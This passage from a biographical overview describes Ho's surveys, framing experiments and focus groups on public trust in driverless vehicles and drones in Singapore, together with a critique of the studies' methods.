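Many of Ho's most frequent co-authors are former students and research staff. Agnes Chuah co-wrote 15 of the listed articles, on nuclear power, food and scientists' public engagement. *Label it or ban it?*, by Chuah, Leong and colleagues, with Ho as last author, used a survey of 1,001 people to study support for labeling or banning nano-food. Jiemin Looi and Alisius Leong worked mainly on nuclear power, Lee on health and social media, and Mengxue Ou on cultured meat. Goh has worked on nano-enabled food, on scientists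 as communicators and, more recently, on self-driving vehicles.

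## Research on public trust in AI

### The driverless car survey

Ho's work on AI goes back at least to 2018, when her team surveyed about 1,000 Singaporeans and permanent residents online about driverless cars, which few of them had probably ridden in. On average, respondents were only slightly willing to use the cars and rated the risks above the benefits. In *What shapes our views of self-driving vehicles* (2022), Ho inferred that people in Singapore probably wouldn't use driverless cars widely even if they became available.

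According to NTU's *Safety concerns determine level of public support for driverless vehicles, finds study* (2021), respondents accepted that driverless cars could save fuel and make elderly and disabled people more independent. But they worried about technical errors, hackers and the tracking of their exact location.

In *Driving without the brain?*, Ho, Leow and Leung (2020) used a survey to examine how willing people were to use driverless cars. Neither general science knowledge nor knowledge of the cars predicted willingness, but emotions, deference to scientists and attention to the media all influenced it. The researchers concluded that the survey supported the cognitive miser model, in which people save mental effort by relying on shortcuts, over the scientific literacy model. Ho had learned much the same account at Wisconsin.

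NTU also counts perceived risks and benefits as value predispositions. This is a loose use of the term, because an opinion about how often driverless cars crash is a judgment of the technology rather than a lasting outlook like religious belief.

### The framing experiment

Framing is the way a communicator presents a subject. One article about driverless cars might focus on the crashes they could prevent and another on the drivers they could put out of work, and both could be accurate. In a study published in February 2021, Ho's team tested how framing affects opinion.

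The team showed 1,006 Singaporeans positive and negative blog posts that framed driverless cars in terms of safety, jobs and the economy, or data collection. It had chosen these frames from an analysis of reports in *The Straits Times*, Singapore's main English-language newspaper. Participants then rated driverless cars on scales such as foolish to wise and dangerous to safe, and said how much they supported the cars.

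Negative information about safety outweighed positive information about other topics. People who read posts saying that driverless vehicles could be dangerous had less favorable attitudes, even if they also read that the vehicles would create well-paid jobs or use data to make life more convenient. Attitudes were stronger when the posts agreed with each other and closer to neutral when they conflicted.

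An experiment like this is better evidence of cause than a survey. But on one of the five attitude scales, participants rated whether driverless cars were dangerous or safe. Unlike a post about jobs, a post about danger bears directly on that scale, so the design may have exaggerated the advantage of the safety frame. The team measured support separately, which reduces the problem.

The participants also answered soon after reading. Ho writes that framing effects don't last and that new information easily disrupts them. She therefore advises communicators to keep supplying small pieces of information and not to worry about being first.

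NTU reports that the survey and the experiment used the same sample, but the experiment's frames came from a newspaper analysis that ran to 2020, two years after the date Ho gives for the survey. The team may have gone back to the same people later, or one of the dates may be wrong.

Ho has offered a possible explanation for why the safety posts were so powerful. She told NTU (2021) that AI is limited in making judgments that involve "human values, moral rights, ethics, and social norms", which could be dangerous when a crash is unavoidable. Another, simpler possibility is that people care more about being hurt than about the job market.

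### From imagined cars to real shuttles

Driverless shuttles now carry the public in Punggol, a residential town in northeastern Singapore. Grab and WeRide run one service, and ComfortDelGro and Pony.ai run another. Wong (2026) reports in *ComfortDelGro begins free autonomous shuttle rides in Punggol* that ComfortDelGro's shuttles took only invited passengers from April 2026 and opened to everyone on June 22. The vehicles still have human safety operators, and CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) describes their work.

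On November 5, 2026, one of Grab's shuttles failed to give way to a woman and child at a crossing. AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (2026) reports that the incident prompted discussion on social media, although in July the Land Transport Authority had called feedback on the trials "overwhelmingly positive". If Ho's experiment is a good guide, such news will affect opinion more than news about convenience.

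The shuttles also allow a better test of acceptance than a survey. Samuel Chng, who heads an urban psychology lab at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, argues in The Straits Times' *The free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point* (2026) that signing up for a free ride may show only curiosity. He would look at whether people keep riding after the novelty and incentives are gone. That test may come soon. According to CNA's *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol* (2026), Grab planned to charge fares for an on-demand service from the last quarter of 2026.

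Ho has also studied people who might gain most from driverless transport. In February and March 2022, she and her graduate student Wenqi Tan held nine focus groups with 60 people, who were parents of young children, older adults or people with disabilities that affect walking. The participants wanted proof that the technology was safe and an easy way to have their concerns addressed.

In the abstract that Ho posted in *New pub on autonomous vehicles in Travel Behav & Soc (with Tan)*, Tan and Ho later criticized public discussion in Singapore for justifying driverless public transport by uncritically pairing older and disabled people as its likely beneficiaries. This is one of the few places where Ho's work on AI questions the case for a technology as well as examining the public's response to it.

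### ATTAIN*SG and the focus groups

By December 2022, Ho was leading a larger project, Achieving Public Trust in AI in Autonomous Vehicles in Singapore (ATTAIN*SG). AI Singapore, a national program supported by the National Research Foundation, funds the project.

The project examines whether people trust the way authorities and companies govern AI, and how this trust affects their acceptance of driverless vehicles. AI Singapore's *ATTAIN*SG* lists four co-investigators, all at NTU. Lyu Chen and Niels de Boer work on the engineering of autonomous vehicles, Hannah Yee-Fen Lim on technology law and Hallam Stevens on the history of technology. The project's stated benefit to society is that authorities could adjust their policies to strengthen trust and so increase acceptance, which assumes that greater acceptance is desirable.

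In *Trustworthiness of AI for autonomous vehicles*, an undated commentary on the National University of Singapore's AI website, Ho and Goh drew on focus groups with 56 members of the public and nine academics and technology developers to examine what makes AI trustworthy in the public's eyes. Trustworthiness here means the qualities that lead people to trust something, as distinct from the trust itself.

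The public wanted five qualities in the AI that drives a vehicle:

- **Functionality:** it can do what the situation requires, including calling for medical help in an emergency.
- **Reliability:** it works accurately every time.
- **Helpfulness:** it assists after an accident, for example by writing a report that helps settle who was liable.
- **Controllability:** a human can take part in the decision when a crash is imminent.
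- **Explainability:** people can find out why it made a decision.

The experts instead said what they thought the public would want. They correctly expected controllability, reliability and explainability to matter. They also thought people would like AI that monitors the inside and outside of the vehicle to keep passengers safe.

One developer added human-likeness, which was not among the public's five factors. AI can easily brake hard or change lanes abruptly, but the developer thought passengers would trust it less if it did, even when the maneuver was safe, because good human drivers brake gradually.

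People also judge the organizations behind the technology. In *Trustworthiness of Policymakers, Technology Developers, and Media Organizations*, Goh and Ho (2024) started from a standard model in which an organization earns trust through ability, benevolence (caring about the people it serves) and integrity. They added acclaim (a good reputation), collaboration, public communication and affiliation, based on six focus groups with the public.

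The experts emphasized ability, integrity and acclaim. The public agreed that reputation mattered, but also wanted policymakers and developers to tell them about new rules and research and ask for their feedback. A developer who followed only the experts' advice might build a strong track record but neglect to talk to future passengers.

Affiliation applied to media organizations. Participants thought that professional ties with policymakers and developers would make reporting more rigorous. This result may not hold in places where people expect journalists to keep their distance from government and business, since the same ties could easily make people trust a news organization less.

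In *New pub on mental models of AI in AVs in TRF*, Ho announced a 2025 paper with Goh on how drivers, non-drivers and technology developers view the risks and benefits of AI in vehicles. It drew on seven focus groups, probably six with the public and one with experts. All three groups saw benefits in future driverless transport services, but they differed most over technological and societal risks. Experts and the public had also disagreed about social risks in Ho's study of cultured meat. But with only nine experts, one or two unusual participants could account for much of the difference.

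### Passenger drones and trust in engineers

Ho and Justin Cheung, a PhD student at her school, then studied drones that fly without a human pilot. A research company surveyed 1,002 citizens and permanent residents online between April 28 and May 17, 2023, using quotas to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Cheung and Ho have published at least four papers from this survey, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separate surveys.

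Three of the papers are about passenger drones. Ho and Cheung (2024) distinguished trust in the AI system from trust in the engineers who build it, whereas most earlier research had considered only trust in the system. The distinction is useful because a passenger might think that today's software is unreliable and still trust its engineers to fix it.

The 2025 paper, in *Scientific Reports*, is about how explaining AI relates to trust in engineers. According to NTU's *Trust in engineers’ skills drives use of unmanned ‘flying cars’* (2026), people who have the algorithms explained to them come to trust that the engineers are skilled, are ethical, and care about their welfare. Only trust in the engineers' skills was linked to favorable views of passenger drones and willingness to use them.

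The study was a survey, and it seems to have measured perceived explainability, or how explainable people thought the AI was. This summary makes it sound like an experiment in which only some people received an explanation. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of research on trust, uses the term "perceived explainability" for a study that closely matches this one. People who already trust engineers may assume that engineers can explain what they build.

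The review covers 20 papers on explainability, which had mixed results. In some, explanations raised trust, particularly when heatmaps showed which parts of an image the AI had relied on. In others, explanations made the task more tiring, slowed people down or had no effect on trust. Explanations from an airline or drone company might therefore not reassure its passengers.

### Delivery drones

In *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, Cheung and Ho (2026) used another part of the 2023 survey to compare knowledge with mental shortcuts. Respondents' support for developing, deploying and publicly funding delivery drones in Singapore averaged 3.65 out of 5.

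The first column of figures below shows each factor's simple correlation with support, and the second shows its standardized coefficient in a model that controls for the other factors.

| Factor | Correlation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Trust in information from authorities | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Trust in information from scientists | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| General tendency to trust AI | 0.46 | 0.11 |
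| Attention to news about the drones | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Knowledge of the drones | 0.25 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Trust in information from business leaders | 0.42 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Perceived risks | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.09 |

People who knew more about the drones supported them more, but the link nearly disappeared once the model included trust in information sources and perceived risks and benefits. Cheung and Ho then tested for indirect links, which Ho's 2010 nanotechnology study had not ruled out. They found that knowledge was associated with support mainly through perceived benefits and through trust in authorities and scientists. They conclude that the deficit and cognitive miser models can both be partly right.

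The average score on the true-or-false knowledge test, which counted "not sure" as wrong, was 3.66 out of 10. Someone who guessed every answer would average 5. Cheung and Ho acknowledge that the low scores could hide a real link between knowledge and support.

They also infer that people discounted information from business leaders, perhaps because they suspected commercial motives. The evidence for this is weak because trust in business leaders correlated at 0.62 with trust in scientists, which made their effects hard to separate. The questions about scientists also included engineers at drone companies, who have commercial interests too.

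People who paid more attention to news about delivery drones were more supportive of them, but this result depends on the kind of coverage. Cheung and Ho had two people code 39 articles on the drones from Singapore, and the tone was mostly neutral or positive. Attention to reports of crashes might have the opposite effect. Cheung and Ho also don't expect trust in authorities to matter in the same way in countries where people distrust their government.

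### What a panel can add

The drone survey questioned people only once, so Cheung and Ho make no causal claims from its results. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could provide stronger evidence about causes. Academic Jobs' *Panel Study Illuminates Pathways from Social Trust to AI Acceptance* describes one published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, which questioned 650 people in Singapore twice about driverless vehicles. The article doesn't name the study's authors. The subject is very close to Ho's, but her involvement is unconfirmed, and the study shouldn't be counted as her work without better evidence.

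The panel researchers found that people who paid attention to news about driverless vehicles had more trust in the developers, regulators and media organizations involved. This trust predicted greater trust in the technology and stronger belief in its benefits, which in turn predicted willingness to use it.

In a panel, researchers can check whether trust in the first survey predicts willingness in the second among people who were equally willing to begin with:

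later willingness = a + b × earlier trust + c × earlier willingness

If b is positive, trusting people ended up more willing than distrusting people who started at the same level. This makes it less likely that willingness came first and produced the trust. A third factor, such as general confidence in the government, could still raise trust now and willingness later. People who drop out between surveys may also differ from those who stay.

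Two surveys are also too few to test a sequence of four stages: news attention, trust in organizations, belief in benefits and willingness. Only one of the three steps between stages can run from the first survey to the second, so the other two must link answers that people gave in the same survey. Four surveys could measure each stage after the one before it.

### When trust is a mistake

A study of what causes trust, however good, can't settle whether people should have it. *Describe or Direct?*, a paper on AI in medical imaging, treats both too little and too much trust as problems. People who trust a good system too little don't use it. People who trust any system too much can fall into automation bias, accepting its output even when it is wrong. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a driverless shuttle can be hurt if it doesn't stop, however much she trusts it.

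Most of Ho's surveys measure how much people trust AI without comparing this with how well the AI performs. The drone survey, for example, measured "general tendency to trust AI" with five statements, one of which was that the respondent would probably trust an AI system even with limited knowledge of it. Agreeing with that statement raises a person's trust score but doesn't show good judgment.

Cheung and Ho warn that acceptance without understanding may be ethically troubling, and that persuasion can backfire if people find it manipulative. They still recommend teaching the public more about AI, partly to secure support. If better-informed people turned out to be more opposed, as they were in the nuclear power studies that Ho's team pooled, anyone following this advice would have to choose between informing people and winning their support.

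Relying on a shortcut can be reasonable. Few passengers can inspect a vehicle's software, so it is sensible to trust a competent regulator, as people do when they board a plane. Whether trust in Singapore's authorities is warranted depends on how well they test these vehicles. Public opinion surveys can't measure this, but Ho's colleagues in engineering and law could help assess it.

### Ho's public statements on AI

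Most of Ho's public comments on AI concern how people respond to it. She and Goh end their commentary by arguing that driverless vehicles need both trustworthy AI and trustworthy organizations, and that developers can't ignore what the public expects.

She has also discussed AI as a tool for her own field. *Science communication with generative AI* (Alvarez, Caliskan and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, collects the opinions of six experts, including Ho. According to the passage that Ho quoted in *New article in Nature Human Behaviour (with Alvarez et al.)*, generative AI can quickly translate or summarize complex information and could transform science communication, but there are many reasons for caution. The passage introduces the whole piece, so it gives little indication of how her opinion differed from those of the other five. Her more recent papers include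 one on AI and misinformation and another on the adoption of generative AI, according to the list of posts beside her *Curriculum Vitae*.

No known statement by Ho addresses AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, or the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe, although she may have discussed these subjects in a talk or interview. Her 2021 remark about human values comes closest to alignment, but she was explaining why blog posts about dangerous cars put people off.
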